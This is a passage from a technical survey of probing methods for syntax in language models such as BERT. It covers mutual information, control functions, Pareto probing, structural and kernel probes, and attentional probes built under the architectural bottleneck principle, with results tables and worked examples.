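### Why every layer comes out equal

Ignoring work has an awkward consequence. Alain and Bengio had started from the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information, so a network's representations contain no more about a property than the sentence $S$ does. Pimentel and colleagues add that they also contain no less if the network never gives two sentences the same representations. They apply this to BERT, a transformer language model in which every token can draw on the whole sentence. If the sentence can be recovered from BERT's vectors, then

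$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

and all the terms are equal. BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence.

The argument assumes that each vector comes from only one position in one sentence. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so a repeated vector would be extremely unlikely. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Counting alone doesn't prove the assumption, since a network could map every sentence to the same vector.

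In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots, give different prompts different final-token vectors with probability one. For any two different prompts, the distance between these vectors is a smooth function of the network's weights, of a kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one, and ordinary gradient descent preserves this for any finite number of steps. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's activations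 without an error.

The theorem doesn't cover BERT, and for decoder-only models it supports a weaker conclusion about single words. In these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token. The first word of *Love is blind* therefore has the same vector as the first word of *Love your neighbour*, although the first is a noun and the second a verb. That vector contains less information about the word's part of speech than the full sentence does. Only the final token's vector identifies the whole text. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but finds that the separation between the closest representations can shrink substantially in long contexts and when the model's numbers are stored at very low precision.

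Where the assumption holds, every layer, taken as a whole, contains the same information about every property of the input. An untrained network contains just as much, because the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues already applies at initialisation. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that numbering every sentence with a different integer preserves as much information as BERT does, and that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematics problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, so training a model cannot add Shannon information about the answer and can only make it easier to compute.

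Pimentel and colleagues accept that, on their definition, the search for syntax in these representations is "nonsensical", since the answer is known in advance. They ask for a rigorous account of how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Interventions have a similar problem if researchers allow arbitrarily complex functions to locate a variable in the activations.

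Experiments confirm that differences between layers can come from the probe. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, for which of 76 words a recording contained. Linear probes gave the highest estimates in the middle layers, which would suggest that later layers had lost information. An MLP gave higher estimates, and retraining all the layers above the probed one gave higher estimates still. The later layers therefore still held much of the information that the linear probes missed, but in a form those probes could not extract. The peak still matters to someone interested in a limited reader, because it shows where a linear function can extract the most.

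### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. A control task keeps the representation and randomises the labels. Their control function $c$ does the opposite, keeping the real labels and replacing the representation with a less informative one. The main kind recovers the word from its vector and looks up a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is the information that this removes:

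$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. With perfect probes it equals $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information that the sentence $S$ adds about the property $T$ once the word $W$ is known. This quantity depends only on the language, so it is the same for any network that satisfies the uniqueness assumption.

To estimate the gain, a researcher trains one probe on $R$ and another on $c(R)$, then subtracts the first cross-entropy from the second. The error is now a difference between two KL divergences:

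$$\mathcal{G} = \big[H_{q_2}(T \mid c(R)) - H_{q_1}(T \mid R)\big] + \mathrm{KL}_1 - \mathrm{KL}_2$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_1$ and $\mathrm{KL}_2$ are the errors of the probes on $R$ and $c(R)$. The estimated gain can be too high or too low, so the guarantee that made the strongest probe attractive no longer holds. Improving one probe can move the estimate further from the true gain.

Zhu and Rudzicz derive an error of the same form for selectivity measured in cross-entropy, and conclude that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their experiments support this conclusion less well than they suggest. Over more than 10,000 training configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and the gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate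 just as weakly, but with correlations this low, how one criterion ranks the configurations is a poor guide to how the other ranks them.

### BERT against word vectors in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT, using fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, as the control. For each language and each kind of vector, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and evaluated it on test data. The two tasks were predicting a word's part of speech and labeling a given link in a dependency tree, for example as subject or object. The table shows the bits of uncertainty left by each probe, and the gain, which the source rounds separately.

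| Language | Tags: BERT | fastText | Gain | Links: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
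| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

BERT beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven languages, but on parts of speech in only five. The gain on dependency labels was largest in English, where fastText leaves one bit of uncertainty about the labels and BERT leaves 0.45. BERT therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText, and accuracy rises from 78% to 91%. Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. They describe the English gain as 12% more information, which is its share of the labels' total entropy of 4.48 bits.

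The true information gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, which made it harder to fit a good probe to BERT's vectors than to fastText's. Treebank size cannot be the whole reason, because Marathi has the smallest treebank and a positive gain, while Finnish has more than 50 times as much data and a negative gain. In Turkish, the data-processing argument implies that the fastText probe gives a better estimate of the information in BERT's vectors than the BERT probe does, even though the fastText probe never received those vectors.

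A second control shows the same problem. One-hot vectors identify each word, so in principle they contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, and BERT's gain over them should be no larger than its gain over fastText. The measured gain over one-hot vectors was larger in every language on both tasks. For English tags, it was 0.41 bits, compared with 0.16 over fastText. A probe on one-hot vectors can only guess at words that never occurred in training, whereas fastText's vectors let a probe generalize to many of them. Even the results from the best of 50 probes therefore reflected how easily the probe could learn the task from the available data.

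### Later versions of the gain

Hewitt and colleagues point out that training separate probes on a baseline and a representation can miss what the representation adds. A representation that encoded part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous would score below a word-level baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Their conditional probe therefore receives both the baseline and the representation. They used it to study the open question of which ELMo layer is better for predicting part-of-speech tags. With separate linear probes, the first layer beat the baseline by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. With conditional probes, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information that the word vectors already supplied.

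Comparing a layer with the model's own estimate also requires equally flexible probes on both. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer of a model that generates human movement predicted the balance of the finished motion better than a calculation from the model's current estimate did, but only the probe had been trained for the purpose. The study therefore counts the knowledge as hidden only if the layer beats an equally flexible probe on the estimate or adds to what that probe can predict.

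*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, the ceiling is the score that the full input allows, and the probe is scored by how much of the distance between them it covers. Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. On data unlike the training data, the variance explained by a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 64% to 40%. The ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, and the floor rose from 1% to 9%, so the share covered went from 78% to 82%. The probe's score fell because the new inputs contained less information about total precision, not because the representation was worse.

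### Limiting the data instead of the probe

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the original position. Mutual information assumes a decoder that knows the true probabilities, which amounts to unlimited training data. They instead consider a learner that starts with prior beliefs and has seen $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

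Both terms are cross-entropies between the true distribution and the learner's current predictions. Processing can raise this quantity, because a useful representation lets the learner predict well after fewer examples. It can also be negative if the representation misleads a learner trained on too few examples. With unlimited data, the quantity approaches the mutual information if the learner's family of models includes the true distribution, and the family's V-information otherwise.

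Pimentel and Cotterell plotted their measure for training sets from one example up to a whole treebank. On English tags, even random word vectors slowly approached fastText, as they should if both identify the word. On English dependency labels with few examples, BERT and its relatives did worse than no representation, while fastText already helped. Voita and Titov's online code adds up a probe's losses as its training set grows, whereas the full curve shows how much data it takes for one representation to overtake another.

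### Pareto probing

Another compromise is to score accuracy and complexity separately. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy alone measures the information in the sentence, while simplicity alone favours representations that only identify the word. They train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both scores. These probes form the Pareto frontier, a curve of the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under this curve within a fixed range of complexity.

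Their clearest result is on dependency parsing, where the probe has to find each word's head. They measured complexity by shuffling the heads within each sentence and checking how well a probe of the same form could fit the shuffled heads on its training data. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT, at 0.27 against 0.25.

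The choice of complexity measure remains open. For linear probes, *Pareto Probing* also uses the rank of the weight matrix $W$ and its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the representation. If every vector were twice as long, a matrix with entries half as large would make the same predictions and count as half as complex. When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. But the one-hot vectors were trained along with the probe, and the penalty applied only to $W$, so training could lower the penalty without changing the predictions by enlarging the vectors and shrinking $W$. This may account for part of their lead. It cannot fully explain BERT's weaker results, because fastText's vectors were fixed and also beat BERT in those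 languages.

Rank doesn't have this problem, but it applies only to linear maps. The ability to fit shuffled labels can be measured for any probe, but it also depends on the training settings. Pimentel and colleagues call measuring complexity a "very open problem" and warn that the choice of measure affects what a researcher concludes. In their earlier paper, they suggested that simple probes appeal to researchers because later parts of a network may need information in a form they can easily use. None of these measures depends on what those later parts can compute.

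## The case for copying the component that reads

A probe's form can also come from a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test whether networks place two words close together when they are close in the syntax tree. The idea of copying an attention head came from later work on this probe.

### Syntax as distance

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, uses the sentence *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. *Chef* is one link away from *was*, while *store*, the word right before *was*, is four links away. The distances determine the tree except for the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is one.

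Word vectors carry much besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a learned matrix $B$ and then measures the squared distance:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \| B h_i - B h_j \|^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these numbers close to the tree distances $\Delta_{ij}$. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \Delta_{ij} - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Hewitt and Manning used squared distance because it worked better, and left open why. The reason may be geometric. If each link in a tree is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. For example, three words in a chain could be at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with squared distances of 1, 1 and 2. Unsquared distances cannot match the number of links when a word has three dependents, because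 that word would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them.

The table shows some of their results on the Penn Treebank. The last column is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same with an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
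| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The probe scores badly on vectors without context, so it cannot simply learn to parse from word identities. A small $B$ is also enough, since using more than 64 or 128 rows didn't improve the trees. BERT's attention heads use vectors of length 64, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the probe needed about as many rows for ELMo, which has no attention heads.

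Distances are symmetric, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which gives the links their direction. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances alone represent neither the direction nor the type of a link. Its Polar Probe extends the structural probe to predict both, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it alongside the original.

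Reviewers suggested that Hewitt and Manning predict each word's head directly, as a bilinear parser does. Hewitt and Manning replied that they wanted to test a much stricter claim, in which the distance between every pair of words matters. But no component of BERT computes the probe's distance $d_B$, so a good fit doesn't show that any component that reads the representations could use these distances.

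### Replacing the distance with a kernel

In White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, the question is why syntax should be available to a linear transformation at all. White and colleagues kept the matrix $B$ but replaced the distance with one derived from a kernel. A kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two vectors are, and equals a dot product after some mapping that nobody needs to compute. Any kernel of this kind defines a distance:

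$$d_\kappa(h_i, h_j)^2 = \kappa(h_i, h_i) - 2\kappa(h_i, h_j) + \kappa(h_j, h_j)$$

If $\kappa$ is the plain dot product of $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$, this is the structural probe again. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is instead

$$\kappa(h_i, h_j) = \exp\left( -\frac{\| B h_i - B h_j \|^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

It equals one when the two transformed vectors coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, with $\sigma$ controlling how fast. The squared distance becomes

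$$d_{\text{RBF}}(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left( -\frac{\| B h_i - B h_j \|^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

This probe is nonlinear but has the same number of trained parameters as the linear one. White and colleagues compared the two on the final layer of multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences per language.

| Language | UUAS: linear | RBF | Distance correlation: linear | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
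| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF kernel improved UUAS significantly in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 points. A polynomial kernel outperformed the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. Since nonlinearity alone didn't help consistently, they examined the RBF kernel's mathematical form for an explanation and found that it resembles attention.

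### How close the kernel is to attention

Write $q$ for the query vector of one token, $k$ for the key vector of another, and $d$ for their length. Expanding the squared distance gives $\|q-k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,q^\top k$. Solving for the dot product and putting it into the exponential that a head computes gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt d}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|q-k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\left(\frac{\|q\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\left(\frac{\|k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)$$

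Song, Jung and colleagues (2020) state this result in full in *Implicit Kernel Attention*. The first factor is an RBF kernel with $\sigma^2 = \sqrt d$. Each of the other two depends only on the length of one vector. White and colleagues make these two factors constant by assuming that all transformed vectors have length one, and they use the same matrix $B$ for queries and keys. The softmax then cancels the constants, so the attention weights are the kernel's values rescaled to sum to one.

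Real heads satisfy neither assumption. The query's length cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every candidate, but the key's length does not. For the query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (3, 3), the kernel favours the first key, which is identical to the query, but the attention head favours the second, because the dot products are 1 and 3. A long key can attract attention from many tokens without being close to any of their queries.

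Sharing one matrix also makes the score symmetric. Combined with unit lengths, it means that no token can score higher with another token than with itself, because the kernel is largest at distance zero. An attention head with separate matrices has neither restriction.

The choice of layer raises another doubt, because no attention head reads BERT's final layer. White and colleagues reply that each layer only adds to the representation it receives, so the final vectors should resemble the earlier ones. This is plausible, but they could have tested it directly by probing an earlier layer.

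Training with the kernel led to a better $B$, which is a simpler explanation for the gains. For any fixed $B$, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does, so both rank the pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear structural probe with the RBF probe's matrix would produce the same trees and the same two scores. The higher UUAS therefore cannot show that BERT encodes syntax in a way that a linear map misses.

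*K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) reports a related problem in predictive coding networks, whose layers repeatedly adjust their activations to reduce prediction errors. Its confidence probe drew on the whole network but provided little information beyond the ordinary output probabilities. The paper recommends checking in advance whether any new probe of this kind is monotonically related to a simpler one.

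The kernel probably helps because it concentrates training on nearby words. Its squared distance can never exceed 2, so training pushes a pair two links apart and a pair ten links apart towards the same maximum, and the gradient vanishes for pairs that are already far apart. Training then mostly separates linked words from unlinked ones, which is what UUAS measures. White and colleagues explain in much the same way why the kernel did less for the distance correlation, which fell in three of the six languages.

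An earlier experiment shows that such an emphasis is enough to produce gains of this size. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the linear distance and changed only the loss. Theirs compares the total length of the correct tree with that of the shortest tree:

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in t} d_B(h_i, h_j) - \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} d_B(h_i, h_j)$$

A matrix can minimise this loss by placing linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart. UUAS rose in seven of nine languages. In English it rose by 11.1 points, more than twice the kernel's gain in a very similar experiment. The distance correlation fell in all nine languages, but when Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation between the two methods shrank to 0.0006.

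The kernel's contribution is harder to isolate because White and colleagues also penalised large or high-rank values of $B^\top B$, and they credit the gains to the kernel in combination with this regularisation. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe and designed their own version. On BERT's last layer, it scored 69.71 against 66.65 for the linear probe, but on BERT-large's last layer it scored only 60.77 against 60.10. Their version applies the exponential to each word separately, so it doesn't test the resemblance to attention.

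### The architectural bottleneck principle

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues copy the attention head itself instead of looking for a formula that resembles it. They argue that a probe should measure how much information a component could use, so it should have the same architecture as that component. The architecture is a bottleneck because a component can't use information that no setting of its weights could extract.

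The principle supports a linear probe for the network's last step, but not necessarily for earlier layers. It also removes the need for a separate complexity penalty, because the component's size already limits the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues compare their method to an ablation in reverse. In an ablation, researchers remove a component and measure how much the network's performance drops, which shows that the component matters but not what it does. Pimentel and colleagues instead freeze everything below the component and test how well a component of that form could perform one particular task.

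To express the answer in bits, they use V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, a set of functions that take a representation and return probabilities for the possible labels. The family must also be able to ignore its input: if one of its functions can return some distribution, another must return that distribution every time. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation $R$ is the lowest expected loss in the family,

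$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[ \log_2 \frac{1}{q(t \mid r)} \right]$$

and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the same quantity when the functions receive no representation. The V-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

V-information equals the mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains all functions. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, V-information is the variance that linear regression explains, up to a constant factor. V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the representation and the property are independent.

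Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when a network processes its input, and Xu and colleagues think this is why learned features are useful. V-information is also easier to estimate, because their bound on the estimation error depends on the complexity of the predictive family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

Hewitt and colleagues showed that training a probe on cross-entropy amounts to estimating $\mathcal V$-information, with the probe's form defining $\mathcal V$. They treat that form as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and say the reasons for choosing it must come from outside the theory. The architectural bottleneck principle provides one such reason.

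### Building the attentional probe

Pimentel and colleagues copied the architecture of attention heads to probe for syntax trees. They froze the network and, for each layer, trained new query and key matrices on that layer's representations. Each matrix maps a representation to 64 numbers, as in the models' own heads. With BERT-base's 768-dimensional representations, the probe has $2 \times 64 \times 768 = 98{,}304$ weights.

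The probe computes a query-key score for every pair of words and applies a softmax to the scores. The resulting attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the weight on word $j$ as the possible head of word $i$. An extra vector represents the root, for words that have no head in the sentence.

These weights form a separate distribution for each word, and the most likely choices may not fit together. Two words could each choose the other as head, for example. Pimentel and colleagues therefore turn the weights into a probability for the whole tree $t$, where the pair $(i,j)$ means that word $i$ has head $j$:

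$$q(t \mid h) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in t} A_{ij}}{\sum_{t'} \prod_{(i,j) \in t'} A_{ij}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible tree. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-1}$ trees with a single root word, so a 15-word sentence has about 29 quadrillion. There is no need to list them, because the matrix-tree theorem shows that the sum equals the determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix, which a computer can calculate in a number of steps proportional to $n^3$. *Structured Prediction Models via the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (Koo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) adapts the theorem to dependency trees, and *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) describes the version with a single root word.

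Training minimises $\log_2 \frac{1}{q(t \mid h)}$ for the correct trees. Estimating $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$, the uncertainty without representations, requires a second probe of the same form. This probe receives a learned vector for each position instead of the word's representation. It can therefore learn general patterns, such as that words tend to attach to a neighbour, but nothing about the particular sentence.

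### A three-word sentence

Take the sentence *She reads books*, in which *reads* is the root and the other two words depend on it. Suppose the probe gives these attention weights:

| Word | Root | She | reads | books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.2 |
| reads | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| books | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.1 |

The bold weights belong to the correct tree, and their product is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Of the nine possible trees, the three with *reads* as root have products of 0.21, 0.07 and 0.03, which sum to 0.31. The products for the three with *She* as root sum to 0.018 and those for the three with *books* as root sum to 0.020, so the total is 0.348.

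To get the same total from the theorem, give each word a column. The first row contains the words' weights for the root. In the other rows, the entry for a possible head is minus the weight that the column's word gives it, and the diagonal entry is the sum of the weights that the column's word gives to all other words:

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ -0.6 & 0.4 & -0.7 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = 0.018 + 0.310 + 0.020 = 0.348$$

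The three terms are the totals for trees with *She*, *reads* and *books* as root. The correct tree therefore has probability $0.21 / 0.348 \approx 0.60$, which gives the probe a loss of 0.73 bits. Assigning equal probability to all nine trees would give a loss of 3.17 bits.

If each word chose its head independently, the correct tree would have a probability of only 0.21 and take 2.25 bits to encode. The other 1.52 bits come from ruling out combinations that are not trees. The softmax's normalisation has no effect here because every tree uses exactly one weight from each row, so dividing a row by its total changes every tree's product by the same factor.

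### What the probe extracted

Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For comparison, they estimated the mutual information between sentences and trees with a deeper parser, which passes each word through an MLP before scoring pairs. They trained 50 versions with random settings and kept the best estimate for each language. The table gives the attentional probe's English results on the best layer of each model.

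| Model | Layer | Extracted (bits) | Estimated total (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 89% |

A head of the usual size could therefore extract most of what the deeper parser found. The percentages are approximate, since a better parser might raise the total. V-information can also exceed mutual information, although Pimentel and colleagues treat mutual information as its ceiling. Suppose a label consists of two bits that are always equal, and a family can only predict each bit separately. Without a representation, the family's lowest average loss is two bits, although the label has one bit of entropy. With a representation that reveals the label, the loss is zero, so the V-information is two bits and the mutual information is only one. The ceiling holds if the family can match the true distribution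 of labels without any representation. A probe that scores a tree's links separately may not be able to do that.

With one shared matrix for queries and keys, the best result was 23 bits. Pimentel and colleagues call this a structural baseline and conclude that earlier probes underestimated what attention could extract. The baseline differs slightly from the structural probe, because it scores pairs by the dot product of $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$ instead of their distance. It does show how much is lost by sharing the matrix, which is about five bits. Losing the direction of the links explains only part of this. Once all the links are in place, choosing the root fixes every direction, and for English sentences, which average 15 words, that choice is worth at most $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits. The shared matrix must therefore also be worse at finding the links themselves.

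The probe could not extract most of the tree from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. V-information therefore distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one, which mutual information generally cannot do.

Results for multilingual BERT were similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but the estimated total was close to 31 bits in Basque and Tamil and only about 15 in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues suspect this is because the Turkish sentences are the shortest, averaging 10 words compared with 13 in Basque and 17 in Tamil. Length can't explain the whole difference, since Turkish has about 1.5 bits per word and Basque about 2.4.

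A last experiment, which involved no training, put the attention weights from BERT's own heads into the tree formula and measured the UAS of the resulting trees. No head in any of the four languages produced trees that closely resembled the treebank's, and all fell far short of the attentional probe. Unlike the probe, BERT's heads have no root vector, which puts them at some disadvantage in this comparison.

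The heads may still use syntax despite this result. Several heads might each follow some kinds of syntactic link. Pimentel and colleagues raise this possibility, and earlier work partly supports it. A head that linked each word to its siblings in the tree would also depend on syntax and still score badly. Other methods start from the trained query and key matrices without requiring a head to reproduce a whole tree.

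### Errors in the estimate

Pimentel and colleagues divide the probe's loss on test data into the uncertainty that an ideal decoder would still have and three kinds of error. With $L$ for the test loss per sentence and $H_q(T \mid R)$ for the trained probe's expected loss over all possible data,

$$L = H(T \mid R) + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) - H(T \mid R)}_{\text{expressivity}} + \underbrace{H_q(T \mid R) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{L - H_q(T \mid R)}_{\text{measurement}}$$

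The expressivity error is what an ideal decoder could extract but no head could. This error is intentional, because the probe is meant to measure that limit. The training error arises when the probe falls short of the best function in its family because of too little data or imperfect optimisation. The measurement error comes from using a finite test set and should be close to zero if the set is large.

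Researchers who train the strongest possible probe try to remove the first two errors together, because their sum is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Under the bottleneck principle, only the training error counts as a fault, so the method works best for components small enough to train well.

If a researcher used a copy of the whole of BERT as a probe, the expressivity error would almost vanish and the training error would probably dominate, so the result would depend mainly on the size of the treebank and the choice of optimiser. Even perfect training would not help much, because such a flexible family of probes would extract nearly everything the representations contain, and the result would again approach the mutual information. For a probe that large, Pimentel and colleagues suggest a measure that accounts for the amount of training data.

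Copying a single MLP layer would be harder than copying a head. At the usual fourfold width, an MLP layer in BERT-base has 48 times as many weights as the attentional probe. It also outputs a vector rather than a set of probabilities, so the researcher would have to add a step to turn the vector into labels. Attention weights also need an extra step when the label is a whole tree.

### Whether the result is an upper bound on use

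Pimentel and colleagues say that their method gives an upper bound on how much information a model uses, not the amount itself. For the attention weights of one head, the bound holds because the head's trained matrices are one of the settings that the probe family allows, so they cannot predict trees better than the best setting does. Extending this to the measured 28.0 bits, or to the whole network, requires further argument.

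Imperfect training can make the estimated V-information too low or too high. If the probe falls short of its best setting, its loss is too high and the estimate is too low, so another setting of the same matrices might extract more. But the starting uncertainty, $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$, also comes from a trained probe, one that sees only positions. If that probe is poorly trained, both the starting uncertainty and the estimate are too high. This second error is probably smaller, because there is less to learn from positions alone.

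The limit also applies only to individual heads. BERT has several heads in each layer, and together they can compute scores that no single 64-dimensional head can. Later layers can combine the heads' outputs, transform them and compare words again, so a head at layer 9 may be able to extract syntactic information that a head at layer 7 cannot. The V-information of one head is therefore not a safe upper bound on how much syntactic information the rest of the network uses, although the mutual information is.

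The family also includes functions that a head cannot compute. The tree normalisation comes from parsing, where *Neural Probabilistic Model for Non-projective MST Parsing* (2017) combined bilinear scores with the matrix-tree theorem. An attention head uses its weights directly to average the other tokens' values, with no requirement that the weights form a tree. In the three-word example, the tree constraint accounted for 1.52 of the bits the probe saved. The position-only probe has the same constraint, so some of this advantage cancels in the V-information, but there is no reason to expect all of it to cancel.

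The figure of 28.0 bits better supports the narrower claim that pairwise scores can largely recover the syntax in BERT's seventh layer, using matrices the size of an attention head's that are trained for this purpose, plus a tree constraint. Pimentel and colleagues leave open how much of this syntax BERT's own heads use.

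## The case for reading through the network's own trained weights

The attentional probe has the same form as BERT's attention heads but learns its own matrices, so it may extract syntax from directions that no real head responds to. To study what a real head responds to, researchers can instead examine its trained $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

These matrices discard most of the representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token's representation has 4,096 dimensions, and a head's query matrix reduces it to 128. Layer normalisation aside, the representation can change in 3,968 independent directions without affecting that head's query vector. A probe trained on the same layer can use all of them.

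The singular value decomposition shows which directions are left. It writes the product of the two matrices as a sum over pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a weight $\sigma_k$:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top h_i)(v_k^\top h_j)$$

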